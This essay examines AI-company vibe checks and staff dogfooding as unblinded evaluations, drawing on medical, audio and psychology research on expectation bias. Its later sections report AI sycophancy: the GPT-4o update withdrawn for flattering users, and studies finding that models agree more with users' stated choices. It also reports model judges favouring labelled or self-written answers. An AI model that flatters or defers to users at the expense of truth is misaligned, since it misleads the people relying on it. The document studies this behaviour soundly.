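# Vibe checks and staff dogfooding as unblinded evaluation of AI models

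## What vibe checks and dogfooding are, and what the testers know

Companies that build AI models have their own staff try each new version before release, partly through informal testing. In a vibe check, someone talks to the model for a while and notes how it feels to use, for example whether it seems helpful, long-winded or a little too eager to agree. In dogfooding, staff use the unreleased model or product in their daily work and report what they like and what breaks. Companies use these impressions to help decide which version to release.

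These trials are usually unblinded, meaning the tester knows which version they are using or what result colleagues hope for. Researchers in medicine and psychology often hide this kind of information from the people rating an outcome, because it can change the rating. AI companies still use informal tests, mainly because testers sometimes notice faults that no formal test was designed to find.

### From checkpoint to release

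A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on ideal responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. Changing the weight of any signal produces a somewhat different model. OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one updated model, which goes forward for review.

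A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, made during or after training, and a company often has several to choose from. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, published in the New York Times, that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for an April 2025 update, each with a slightly different recipe. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, tried those on some users, and put the users' favourite through a vibe check. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report released with that model in April 2026, likewise describes evaluations of multiple "snapshots" from training as well as of the "production release candidates".

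As of May 2025, OpenAI sorted its reviews of new models into four kinds. Offline evaluations ran a candidate through fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations checked mostly for direct harm by a malicious user, and a bad result could block the launch; OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. In small A/B tests, a few users got the new version, and OpenAI compared it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In vibe checks, internal experts spent considerable time with each new model to catch what the automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. OpenAI describes these experts as experienced model designers who thoroughly know its Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave. It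 says their work involves some "judgment and taste".

OpenAI lists the vibe check before the A/B test, though its list may not be chronological. The newspaper places the vibe check after the A/B test, when one candidate has already won with users. The order matters because testers who do the vibe check after the A/B test can know which candidate won.

Developers do much of the sorting of candidate models with benchmarks before anyone judges them informally. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture from a course on post-training, Lambert says that benchmark numbers drive every training decision the course covers, including which checkpoint ships. But benchmarks can't reliably separate models with close scores. When Lambert's group ran the same tests on the same models three times, the scores on most of the harder benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of between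 0.25 and 1.5 points. Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announcements as noise. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with tiny differences in their headline scores. Lambert thinks people learned how the two differed only by using them. Candidates from a single company's training programme are probably even closer. If so, informal judgement matters most when candidates are nearly tied, which is also when a small bias can change which one is chosen.

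OpenAI has since added another kind of review, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the older model's reply and has the candidate write a new one. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to forecast how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would appear after release, and its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The conversations are a much wider sample of ordinary use than any group of staff could produce by hand. However, the forecasts covered faults such as lying about tools or writing disallowed sexual content. OpenAI did not try to measure whether people would like working with the model, which is still judged through A/B tests and by staff.

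### Testing by feel, and testing by use

Ordinary users run vibe checks as well. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) calls this "vibe-testing" and formally defines it as evaluation through interaction in which the evaluator adapts both the input and the criteria for judging the output. A benchmark gives every model the same questions and marking scheme, whereas a vibe-tester brings questions from their own work and marks the answers by what they care about. The paper draws on a survey and 40 public model comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites to identify seven dimensions of input, such as how much a prompt leaves unsaid, and eleven of output, from correctness and clarity to whether the exchange feels human.

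The survey had 51 respondents, all volunteers who answered posts on social media. 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had met a model that "felt" significantly different from what its benchmark scores would suggest. 92% said they judged models by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by fit with their workflow. The respondents were users, most of them technical (47% experts in AI or machine learning, 47% other technical practitioners, 6% neither), and the survey was not designed to sample laboratory staff. People who volunteer for a survey about testing models probably test models more than most, so the 82% is a poor guide to users in general. The survey cannot show whether the 86% reflects something real that benchmarks miss or impressions that came partly from what respondents had heard about a model beforehand.

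Another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on how much a verdict depends on the judge. Itzhak and colleagues wrote profiles of four imaginary users and had language models compare pairs of answers to short Python problems on each user's behalf. If only one answer was correct, it won; otherwise the judges chose according to the profile's priorities. With the benchmark's original prompts, the judges acting for a beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to the older GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons, while those acting for an advanced developer preferred it in 88%. The beginner's profile gave most weight to clarity and a human manner, and the developer's to workflow fit. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit the beginner, the beginner's figure rose to 94%, but after a neutral rewording it was 8%.

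The winner changed when only the criteria changed, and again when the questions changed. The result about criteria is better supported. Six graduate students who judged a small sample agreed with the machine judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement on the personalised prompts was low and the check was inconclusive. The study also covered only single answers to coding problems, and its users were invented. Even so, a company whose testers all resembled the advanced developer would have had little reason to suspect that beginners might prefer the other model.

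Dogfooding is older than AI products. In 1988 Paul Maritz, a manager at Microsoft, sent a colleague an email titled "Eating our own Dogfood", which urged more use of the company's network software inside the company, and the phrase spread from there. Anthropic's staff call their version "ant fooding". In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, explains that new features go first to everyone at the company and to some early customers. A feature has to reach a set number of active users, and keep enough of them, before the public gets it. These features belong to the harness, the software around a model that shapes how it behaves in a product, but staff use unreleased models in much the same way. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, some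 weeks before the system card came out. The card includes a section of staff impressions, which Anthropic asks readers to take as "illustrative, rather than as evidence" for or against the formal evaluations.

A vibe check is deliberate and fairly short, and the tester can put the same prompt to two versions and compare the answers. Dogfooding goes on for days or weeks of real work, so it can reveal faults that appear only in a long session or a messy codebase. It is worse for comparing versions, because staff often use one version and then the next, their tasks change in between, and they usually know the date of the switch.

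Vibe checks and dogfooding are also better at finding faults than at ranking versions of a model. One reproducible example is enough to show that a model ends conversations too early, and the hopes of the person who found it hardly matter. Judging which version is better overall requires weighing many impressions, so the tester's hopes can influence the result much more.

### What an unblinded tester knows

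Staff who try a new model may know which version it is, what the change was meant to improve, who made the change, what colleagues think of the model and what decision depends on the verdict. Published descriptions of testing show staff sharing some of this knowledge. Anthropic's staff discussed Claude Mythos Preview in internal Slack channels, and Anthropic drew on those discussions for the impressions in the system card. Anyone who read such a channel before trying the model would have seen colleagues' verdicts before forming their own. OpenAI mentions no step in its vibe checks that hides the version from the expert.

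Outside testers can be in a similar position. *Behind the model launch* (2026), Anthropic's promotional article about customers who had early access to Claude Opus 4.6, says that their assessments "directly shape" the version that ships, and the customers plainly knew this. At Lovable, whose product builds apps, engineers booked time for vibe checks, and the engineering lead compared the occasion to Christmas. At bolt.new, which makes a similar product, testers held back their early impressions so as not to bias one another. This is a sensible precaution against rater contamination, the spread of opinion among raters until their judgements are no longer independent, but everyone at bolt.new still knew that the model was Anthropic's latest.

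In blind tests, the tester usually sees two versions in random order under neutral labels such as A and B, and someone else keeps the key, but this hides less than people might expect.

| What the tester may know | What remains once the labels are neutral |
|---|---|
| Which version it is | Nothing, unless the tester recognises it by its style |
| What the change was meant to improve | The tester can still look for the promised improvement, and may use it to guess which version is new |
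| Who made it | The tester may know that a friend's work is in the comparison, but not under which label |
| What colleagues think of it | Earlier opinions no longer attach to a label, but colleagues can still compare notes on A and B |
| What decision hangs on the rating | All of it: the tester still knows that a launch is near |

Some of this knowledge helps testers find faults. A tester who has heard that the new version handles memory differently will test its memory, and may find a fault that an uninformed tester would miss. A company that withholds the purpose of a change therefore misses some faults but gets a less biased comparison.

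### Noise, expectation bias and shared taste

A tester's rating can be wrong for several reasons, which need different remedies. Random noise is variation due to chance, such as which prompt the tester tried, which answer the model gave, or what mood the tester was in. Expectation bias is a change in the rating caused by what the tester knows or hopes about the version, rather than by what it does. Shared taste is a preference common among the testers, such as for terse answers or dry humour, that the eventual users may not share.

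It helps to write the rating as a sum:

rating = merit + shared taste + expectation + noise

Merit here means how well the version serves the people who will use it. Suppose the noise in each tester's rating has a standard deviation of one point on a seven-point scale. If the testers judge independently, the noise in their average falls with the square root of their number, to 0.2 points for 25 testers and 0.1 for 100. Now suppose every tester also adds half a point because the version is the new one. The average is then half a point too high with either number of testers, and a larger group only makes the company more confident in the wrong number. Half a point from the testers' shared taste has the same effect.

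Blinding controls expectation bias. A tester who doesn't know which version is new may still hope that it is better, but can't give it an extra half point for being new. Reducing noise still requires more testers and more prompts.

Blinding does not remove the effect of shared taste, because testers can still see the trait they like in the answers. Twenty engineers who like terse replies will pick the terse version even when they don't know which version is which. Their agreement may look like strong evidence because they reached it independently and blind. To detect the error, the company needs testers with different tastes or a measure that does not depend on what testers like. Users have their own tastes too. The people who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update in its A/B test had no stake in the launch, and they liked a model that OpenAI withdrew within days for sycophancy, the tendency to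 flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their interests.

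## How knowing which model is new changes a rating

The half point that testers added for newness in the example above was invented. To measure the real effect, a researcher has to keep what is being rated the same and change only what the raters know about it. Medical researchers have done this more often than anyone else, because a doctor who hopes a treatment works may see an improvement where a colleague who doesn't know which patients received it sees none. A tester's hopes can also change the prompts they write, and so the answers they get, but knowing which model is new can change a rating even when the output is the same.

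### Two assessors for the same patient

Some clinical trials have two assessors judge the same patients, one who knows which patients received the new treatment and one who doesn't. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) compares the two assessors' verdicts in 21 such trials with usable data, covering 4,391 patients. Each trial had a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each assessor, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure in the treated group divided by the odds of failure in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. They then divided the unblinded assessor's odds ratio by the blinded one's. The result averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which means that the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on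 average.

A few changed verdicts are enough to do this. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and the blinded assessor counts 50 failures in both. The odds ratio is 1, and the treatment does nothing. The unblinded assessor counts 11 of the treated group's failures as successes and agrees about everyone else. The odds of failure in the treated group become 39 to 61, and the odds ratio falls to 0.64. The treatment now looks fairly effective, even though the two assessors agree about 189 of the 200 patients.

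In the real trials, the assessors disagreed more often than that, but many of their disagreements cancelled out. They agreed on a median of 78% of patients in the 12 trials with data on agreement. Across all 21 trials, changing the unblinded verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. So if an AI company finds that informed and uninformed testers usually agree, that is only weak evidence that the informed testers' ratings are unbiased.

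The unblinded assessors were also more lenient with everyone. They recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors did in the control groups, and 35% fewer in the groups that received the new treatment.

The ratio varied widely around the average, from 0.02 in the trial that most exaggerated the benefit to 14.4 in the trial with the most bias the other way. The unblinded assessors gave the more favourable estimate in 15 of the 21 trials. Some of the trials were small, so chance probably accounts for part of the extremes, but the variation was greater than chance alone would produce. Subtracting the 36% from an unblinded result would therefore not reliably give the true one. The two assessors also often differed in ways other than blinding. For instance, one might examine a wound directly while the other looked at a photograph. Every trial had at least one possible problem of this sort,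 though the results did not clearly depend on them.

A second review is closer to a vibe check, which usually ends in a graded opinion. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, found 24 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had scored patients on a scale, for example for the severity of an illness. The unblinded assessors' estimates of benefit were larger by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). If patients' scores have a standard deviation of ten points, that adds 2.3 points to the apparent benefit. The results again varied between trials by more than chance would explain, and the researchers could not find the reason.

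### Why comparisons between trials find less

Other researchers have compared whole trials that had blinded assessors with trials that did not, and most have found little or no difference. The best-known example is *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), by Moustgaard and colleagues. They compared blinded and unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which pool trials of similar treatments and covered 1,153 trials in all. On average, the unblinded trials did not report larger benefits, even when the outcome was a matter of judgement.

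Two other studies had similar results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of earlier work, pooled four comparisons between trials and found no average effect of blinding the assessors. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* also found no average effect in 858 trials, looking at side effects instead of benefits. In contrast, *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled 12 studies of yes-or-no outcomes, covering 1,579 trials, and found signs that unblinded assessment exaggerates benefits, though with low certainty.

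| Source | Comparison | Outcomes | Unblinded relative to blinded (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012 | Two assessors, same patients | Yes or no, mostly subjective | Ratio of odds ratios 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2013 | Two assessors, same patients | Scores on a subjective scale | Benefit larger by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40) |
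| *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* | Different trials | Subjective and objective together | Ratio of odds ratios 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
| *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* | Different trials | Subjective harms | Ratio of odds ratios 1.01 (0.92 to 1.11) |

When two assessors judge the same patients in the same trial, the treatment, the dose and the quality of the research are identical for both, so any difference in their verdicts must come from the assessors or from how they made the assessment. When researchers compare one trial with another, all of those things can differ as well. An unblinded trial might have used a lower dose or sicker patients, and either could hide an assessor's bias. The assessors in many unblinded trials may also have had no strong hopes, so there may have been little bias to find. Moustgaard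 and colleagues said that blinding may matter less than people think, or that their method may not have been sensitive enough to detect its effect.

The comparisons within trials have their own weakness, because few investigators use two assessors and those who do may be the ones with most reason to suspect bias. Together, the two bodies of evidence suggest that knowing the treatment can change a rating of the same patient, sometimes by a lot, but doesn't visibly inflate the results of unblinded trials in general.

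Comparisons within trials are more informative for a company choosing between two checkpoints. The company wants to know whether its own testers, who hope for a particular result, would rate the same two models differently if they didn't know which was which. An average over a thousand trials with all sorts of assessors is little help with that. But the medical figures don't show how large the bias would be among the company's testers.

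A staff tester is also like a patient, because the tester both uses the product and reports on it. The overview *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which patients who knew their treatment exaggerated the outcomes they reported by 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice the figure for assessors. Part of that may be a real improvement, because someone who expects less pain may feel less. A tester who expects a better model may likewise enjoy using it more. Customers won't share that enjoyment unless they also expect a better model, perhaps from reading the launch announcement.

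### Loudspeakers and the people who sell them

The closest industrial parallel to a vibe check is an experiment at Harman International, a maker of audio equipment. Sean Olive had recently joined the company to introduce blind listening tests, and met strong opposition. Olive (2009) recalls in *The Dishonesty of Sighted Listening Tests* that some of the marketing, sales and engineering staff believed trained audio professionals like themselves were not influenced by knowing which product they were hearing, so he and a colleague tested them.

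Toole and Olive (1994), in *Hearing is Believing vs. Believing is Hearing*, had 40 listeners rate four loudspeakers. All 40 worked for Harman companies, and Harman made three of the loudspeakers. Two of Harman's, G and D, were large and expensive and had the same cabinet and drivers, but two engineers had tuned them slightly differently. Harman's third, S, was small, cheap and plastic, but had done surprisingly well in earlier tests. T was a competitor's large, well-reviewed model. In the first experiment, 25 people listened with a cloth screen hiding the loudspeakers, while the other 15 could see them and knew each one's brand, model and price. They rated the loudspeakers on a ten-point scale, where a difference of 0.5 points meant a slight preference and 1.5 points a moderate one.

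Both groups liked G and D best. The listeners who could see the loudspeakers rated the competitor's T above S, while the blind group rated S slightly higher. Toole and Olive then had four experienced listeners do the test twice, first blind and then sighted. They gave the four loudspeakers similar ratings in the blind test. When they could see the loudspeakers, their ratings of G and D rose by about the size of a moderate preference, while T's rose slightly and S's fell slightly.

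Company loyalty can explain only part of this, because the employees marked down one of their own company's products and marked up a rival's. They seem to have given better ratings to whatever looked like a good loudspeaker, and many of the sighted listeners admitted that, before the music started, they had expected S to sound inferior. Staff at an AI company might likewise rate a small, cheap model below a larger one from the same company because they know its size.

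Knowing the product also made listeners less sensitive to what they heard. Halfway through, Toole and Olive changed the loudspeakers' positions in the room, which changes how they sound. The blind listeners had no clear preference with the first arrangement and strong preferences with the second, while the sighted listeners' ratings barely changed. In the second experiment, the choice of music affected the blind ratings but barely affected the sighted ones. Treating a rating as the simple sum of merit, shared taste, expectation and noise therefore makes unblinded testers look more reliable than they are, because expectation can also reduce the weight they give to merit. A tester who knows that a version is new might add half a point for that and also overlook something it does worse.

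Experience gave no protection. The experienced listeners were more consistent than the others, but seeing the loudspeakers influenced them just as much.

The experiment was small, and the second part had only four listeners, who all took the blind test first. Its evidence that seeing the loudspeakers changed their ranking is borderline, with a p-value of 0.03 or 0.08 depending on the statistical correction. All four loudspeakers were also fairly good, and Toole and Olive thought the strength of the bias would be different if they had differed more. Models considered for release are often close in quality too, so this limit doesn't weaken the comparison much. The difference in visual cues may weaken it more, because a loudspeaker has a size, a finish and a price, while a new checkpoint may have only a name and a date. However, some testers may have spent months working on the checkpoint, which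 could bias them more strongly.

### The same AI under different descriptions

No published study appears to compare blinded and unblinded ratings of the same checkpoints by a company's staff. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers misled volunteers about an AI system.

Early studies found that a description alone could change people's opinions. Kosch and colleagues, in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI would adapt the task to them, although there was no such AI. The people who believed in it expected to do better and afterwards thought they had, but their scores were no higher. In 2023, Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none, then had them talk to it. Those who believed that it cared about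 them found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective than the others did, though the chatbot was the same.

People don't always believe what an experimenter tells them. In a 2024 experiment, Kloft and colleagues told some participants that an AI, again imaginary, would make them worse at recognising letters. Participants still expected it to help. People may have such high hopes for AI that a discouraging description does little to lower them.

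People who expect more from a system don't always rate it higher after using it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. For one round the researchers said that machine learning was correcting the cursor's movements, and for another that the mouse was responding to signals from a sensor on the student's other hand. The students expected to do better in both rounds. Afterwards they rated the mouse no easier to use and the task no less demanding than in the round with no supposed AI, and their speed and accuracy didn't change. With 28 people, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Clicking on targets also gives people much clearer feedback than reading a chatbot's advice does, because each click either hits or misses.

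*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a vibe check. Each of 162 people was given one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Before starting, they saw a page with a model's name, its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page was accurate. Another third saw the page for a stronger model than their own, so someone using GPT-3.5 might be told it was GPT-5. The rest saw the page for a weaker model. Everyone then used their model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

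Before they had typed anything, the people with the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, and those with the unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not disappear, even though the people with the flattering description were using weaker models on average, because the researchers could not oversell the strongest models or undersell the weakest. If use had fully corrected the first impressions, the people with the unflattering description should have ended up rating their models higher.

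The model people used affected the quality of their finished work, but its description had no significant effect. How well someone did was not significantly linked to how their opinion of the model changed during the session. Opinions improved among people who felt the model had met their expectations and among those who had become more confident working with it. The description swayed frequent chatbot users as easily as infrequent ones.

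The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Ratings moved towards the model's real ability after just one short session, and staff who use a model every day for three weeks have more time to change their minds. The raters were also paid participants from an online panel who had not helped build the models and had no special skill in judging them. High expectations can even lower a model's ratings. The more the page had oversold the model, the further its ratings fell with use. If colleagues promise too much for a new checkpoint, some testers may mark it down out of disappointment.

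Several other recent experiments point the same way, though with less detail or weaker designs:

- Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, described the AI in a job interview training system as either basic or advanced. People who read the advanced description agreed more with its assessments, rated it more favourably and were more willing to use its output.
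- Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, ran two experiments with a total sample of 1,260. Higher expectations led to better ratings for suggestions of equal quality, and the distortion grew with the gap between the expectation and the actual performance.
- Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered people a choice between a model with five stars for performance and one with three stars but a better energy rating. Both were GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who chose three stars reported lower satisfaction than the 105 who chose five (a median of 5.33 against 6.00). Since people picked their own model, the groups may have differed from the start, so this result is weaker than those from experiments that assigned the descriptions at random.

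Labels also affect language models used as raters, so a company that replaces its human raters with a model may not avoid the problem. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) put false names on writing by three models. Gemini preferred Claude's writing about 11% of the time when there were no labels, but preferred writing falsely labelled as Claude's about 51% of the time. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), the model judges favoured answers that researchers had dated to 2025 over answers they had dated to 1950.

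Showing names doesn't always increase favouritism, however. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight machine judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions. The judges tended to favour their own answers even when the names were hidden, and showing the names reduced this by about a tenth of a place in the ranking. The judges were evidently responding to something in the answers themselves, as human testers can when they share a taste.

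### Why "feels smarter" is easy to sway

Expectations probably affect subjective, graded and ambiguous outcomes most. The medical evidence for this is reasonable but not conclusive. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had independent raters score how much each outcome depended on the assessor's judgement, from a laboratory reading at the low end to an overall impression of improvement at the high end. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.55 in trials with clearly subjective outcomes, a large exaggeration, and 0.93 in those with moderately subjective outcomes, which is close to none. But both figures were very uncertain, and a formal test found no significant relationship between subjectivity and bias.

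Graded scales leave room for bias because neighbouring points mean nearly the same thing. A tester who is unsure whether an answer deserves a five or a six can give the new version a six without feeling unfair. If they do this in half of their ratings, the new version's average rises by half a point, though no single rating looks wrong.

People rely on a label more when they can't tell how good an answer is. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested this with chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, some of which carried a label showing, for example, the chatbot's confidence or sources. Before participants learned which answers were correct, they could hardly tell them apart, giving correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. The labels had small effects on their ratings at this stage, but those effects largely disappeared once the researchers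 revealed which answers were correct.

"It feels smarter" has all three weaknesses: it is an overall impression, its verdicts range from "a bit" to "a lot", and nobody will later reveal the right answer. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, the description affected how intelligent people expected the model to be (0.66 standard deviations) more than how useful and easy to use they expected it to be (0.43).

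## How testers' expectations change what the model says

A tester's hopes can change the evidence as well as the tester's judgment of it, because a model's answers depend on what the tester types. This differs from medicine, where a doctor who hopes that a wound has healed may misjudge the wound but doesn't change it by hoping. So even someone who judged the tester's conversation fairly would be judging a biased sample of what the model can do.

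Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, draws a similar distinction in schools. A teacher who overestimates a pupil may mark the pupil's work too generously, which changes the marks but not what the pupil knows. The teacher may also treat the pupil differently, so that the pupil learns more and the mistaken belief comes true, which Jussim calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a pupil keeps what they have learned, while a tester's encouragement doesn't change the checkpoint, so customers who ask differently won't get the better answers.

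### Clever Hans

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed able to read, do sums and name the day of the week for a given date. He tapped his hoof to answer questions from his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. Von Osten apparently believed in the horse's abilities, and Hans also answered some other people. Oskar Pfungst tested whether Hans could still answer when nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that he alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner did know, so that tiredness or the strange conditions couldn't explain Hans's failures.

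In one test, Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew what was on the card, and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner didn't. To test arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated each sum knowing the total, Hans got 29 of 31 right.

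Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 (6%) in which he certainly couldn't. This showed that Hans was getting the answer by watching the questioner. Popular accounts, such as Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, sometimes mistakenly attribute these percentages to Pfungst's test of whether Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer.

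After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they relaxed and their heads rose a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst later played the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while people thought of a number. Of the 25 people he tested, 23 made the same movement, rarely by as much as a millimetre, and few noticed themselves doing it. In a related experiment, people he had told about such movements found them hard to suppress, so warning testers about their own bias may not be enough.

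Von Osten tested his own theory, that Hans could hear him speaking inwardly. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten blocked the supposed sound, for example with lined ear-muffs, and all 28 right when he let it through. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans gave some correct answers even with the sound supposedly blocked. Von Osten had probably been giving the horse the cues his theory required. Staff who have a theory about the best way to prompt a new model could confirm it just as easily, by putting more care into the prompts they expect to work.

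### Rats and schoolchildren

Hans was one horse with a few questioners, but in 1963 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published an experiment that varied people's expectations at random. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes how 12 psychology students each received five rats of the same strain to train in a maze. Rosenthal told six students that their rats were bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs were bred to be bad at them. The supposedly bright rats did better from the start, and some of the supposedly dull ones wouldn't leave the starting position.

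The students with "bright" rats said they had been friendlier to them and had handled them more often and more gently. The handling could explain the difference in performance. But the students reported this after the experiment, when they knew how their rats had done, and those with successful rats may have remembered being kinder than they were.

Rosenthal and Jacobson then tried the idea in a Californian elementary school. In May 1964, the teachers gave their pupils an intelligence test that the researchers said would predict which children were about to make rapid progress. That autumn, the researchers casually named about a fifth of the children as likely "spurters" at the end of a staff meeting. They had chosen the names from a table of random numbers. By the end of the school year, the named children had gained more in IQ than the others, mainly in the first and second grades. The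 teachers also described them as happier and more curious. Among the unnamed children, teachers gave worse ratings to those who gained more IQ points.

Psychologists have argued about the size of this effect ever since. Jussim points out that five of the named children had hardly believable gains, such as from 17 to 110 and from 113 to 211. Without those five, the difference between the groups disappears. Rosenthal soon repeated the experiment at another school and found no effect, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) recounts. Only about a third of later attempts to show a self-fulfilling prophecy succeeded. Critics took this to mean the effect wasn't real, while its defenders replied that chance alone would have made only about 5% of the attempts succeed.

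The defenders were probably right that the effect exists, but it is usually small. From studies of ordinary classrooms, where no researcher had misled the teachers, Jussim puts it at about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. That is how much better a pupil later does, after allowing for earlier achievement, when the teacher's expectation is one standard deviation higher. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, conclude that expectations may predict pupils' results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. An AI company's staff may also have good reasons for their expectations, such as better benchmark scores, so a tester who expected a better model and got better answers hasn't necessarily biased the test.

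Two of Jussim's other findings suggest when testers' expectations would matter most. The effect was stronger when researchers misled teachers early in the school year, before they knew the pupils. A vibe check also comes early, when a tester may know little about a checkpoint beyond what colleagues have said. Teachers' expectations also predicted the grades they gave better than they predicted standardised test scores. An expectation can affect a grade by changing both what the pupil learns and how the teacher marks the work. A tester who writes the prompts and then rates the answers can likewise bias the result at both steps.

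### Choosing, wording and retrying

A hopeful tester can influence a model more directly than von Osten influenced his horse, because the tester decides what to ask. Someone who has heard that a new version is better with long documents will tend to try those. If the same training made the model worse at short questions, this tester may not find out.

Testers' expectations may also affect how they word the prompt. Someone who expects a good answer may explain the problem properly, while a doubtful colleague may just paste in a few lines. Itzhak and colleagues found that rewriting questions to suit a beginner can change which of two models wins. They changed the prompts deliberately and by quite a lot, but a tester's wording could have a smaller effect of the same kind.

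A hopeful tester may blame a bad answer on bad luck or an unclear prompt and try again, but has no reason to repeat a success. Suppose a checkpoint succeeds in 60% of attempts, and the tester retries each failure once. Of 100 tasks, 60 succeed on the first attempt and 24 of the remaining 40 succeed on the retry, so the tester remembers 84 successes. If the tester gave the old version only one attempt at each task, the new version would seem 24 percentage points better even if the two were identical.

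If the chance of success is p, retrying each failure once raises the apparent success rate to p + (1 − p)p. The increase is largest when p is 50%, at 25 percentage points. A doubtful tester can make the opposite error by repeating each success to check that it wasn't a fluke and counting it only if the second attempt also succeeds, which lowers the apparent rate to p × p.

| Success rate per attempt | Apparent rate with one retry after a failure | Apparent rate if every success must happen twice |
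|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 60% | 84% | 36% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% |

These figures assume that every task is equally hard. If the checkpoint always solved 60 of the tasks and never solved the other 40, retrying with the same prompt would not help. Luck on one retry could therefore raise an average success rate of 60% to at most 84%, although a better prompt on the second attempt could raise it further.

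Keeping a record of every attempt solves this problem. The hopeful tester made 140 attempts, of which 84 succeeded, a rate of 60%. But the record can't correct for which tasks the tester chose or how well they worded the prompts.

There is little direct evidence about how much any of this happens when people test AI models. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, a flattering description of the model didn't significantly change the quality of people's work, which suggests that high hopes didn't lead them to get much more out of it. But staff in a vibe check have more freedom than these participants, who had only a short session and worked on tasks the researchers had set, so they couldn't choose ones that suited the model.

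### When the model follows the tester's opinion

A model can also pick up the tester's opinion from the prompt and agree with it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists a study by Sharma and colleagues, first published in 2023, among the early work on this behavior. They tested whether five AI assistants tailored answers to users' views, deferred to users on matters of fact or repeated users' mistakes.

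Newer models still agree more often when the user states a preference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models for yes-or-no advice on 20 decisions between two reasonable options, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take. Parikh asked about each option in turn, so that a model's own preference cancelled out. When the user first stated a choice, as in "I've settled on Luna", and then asked whether it was the better one, the models said yes 24 percentage points more often, on average, than when the user only asked. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

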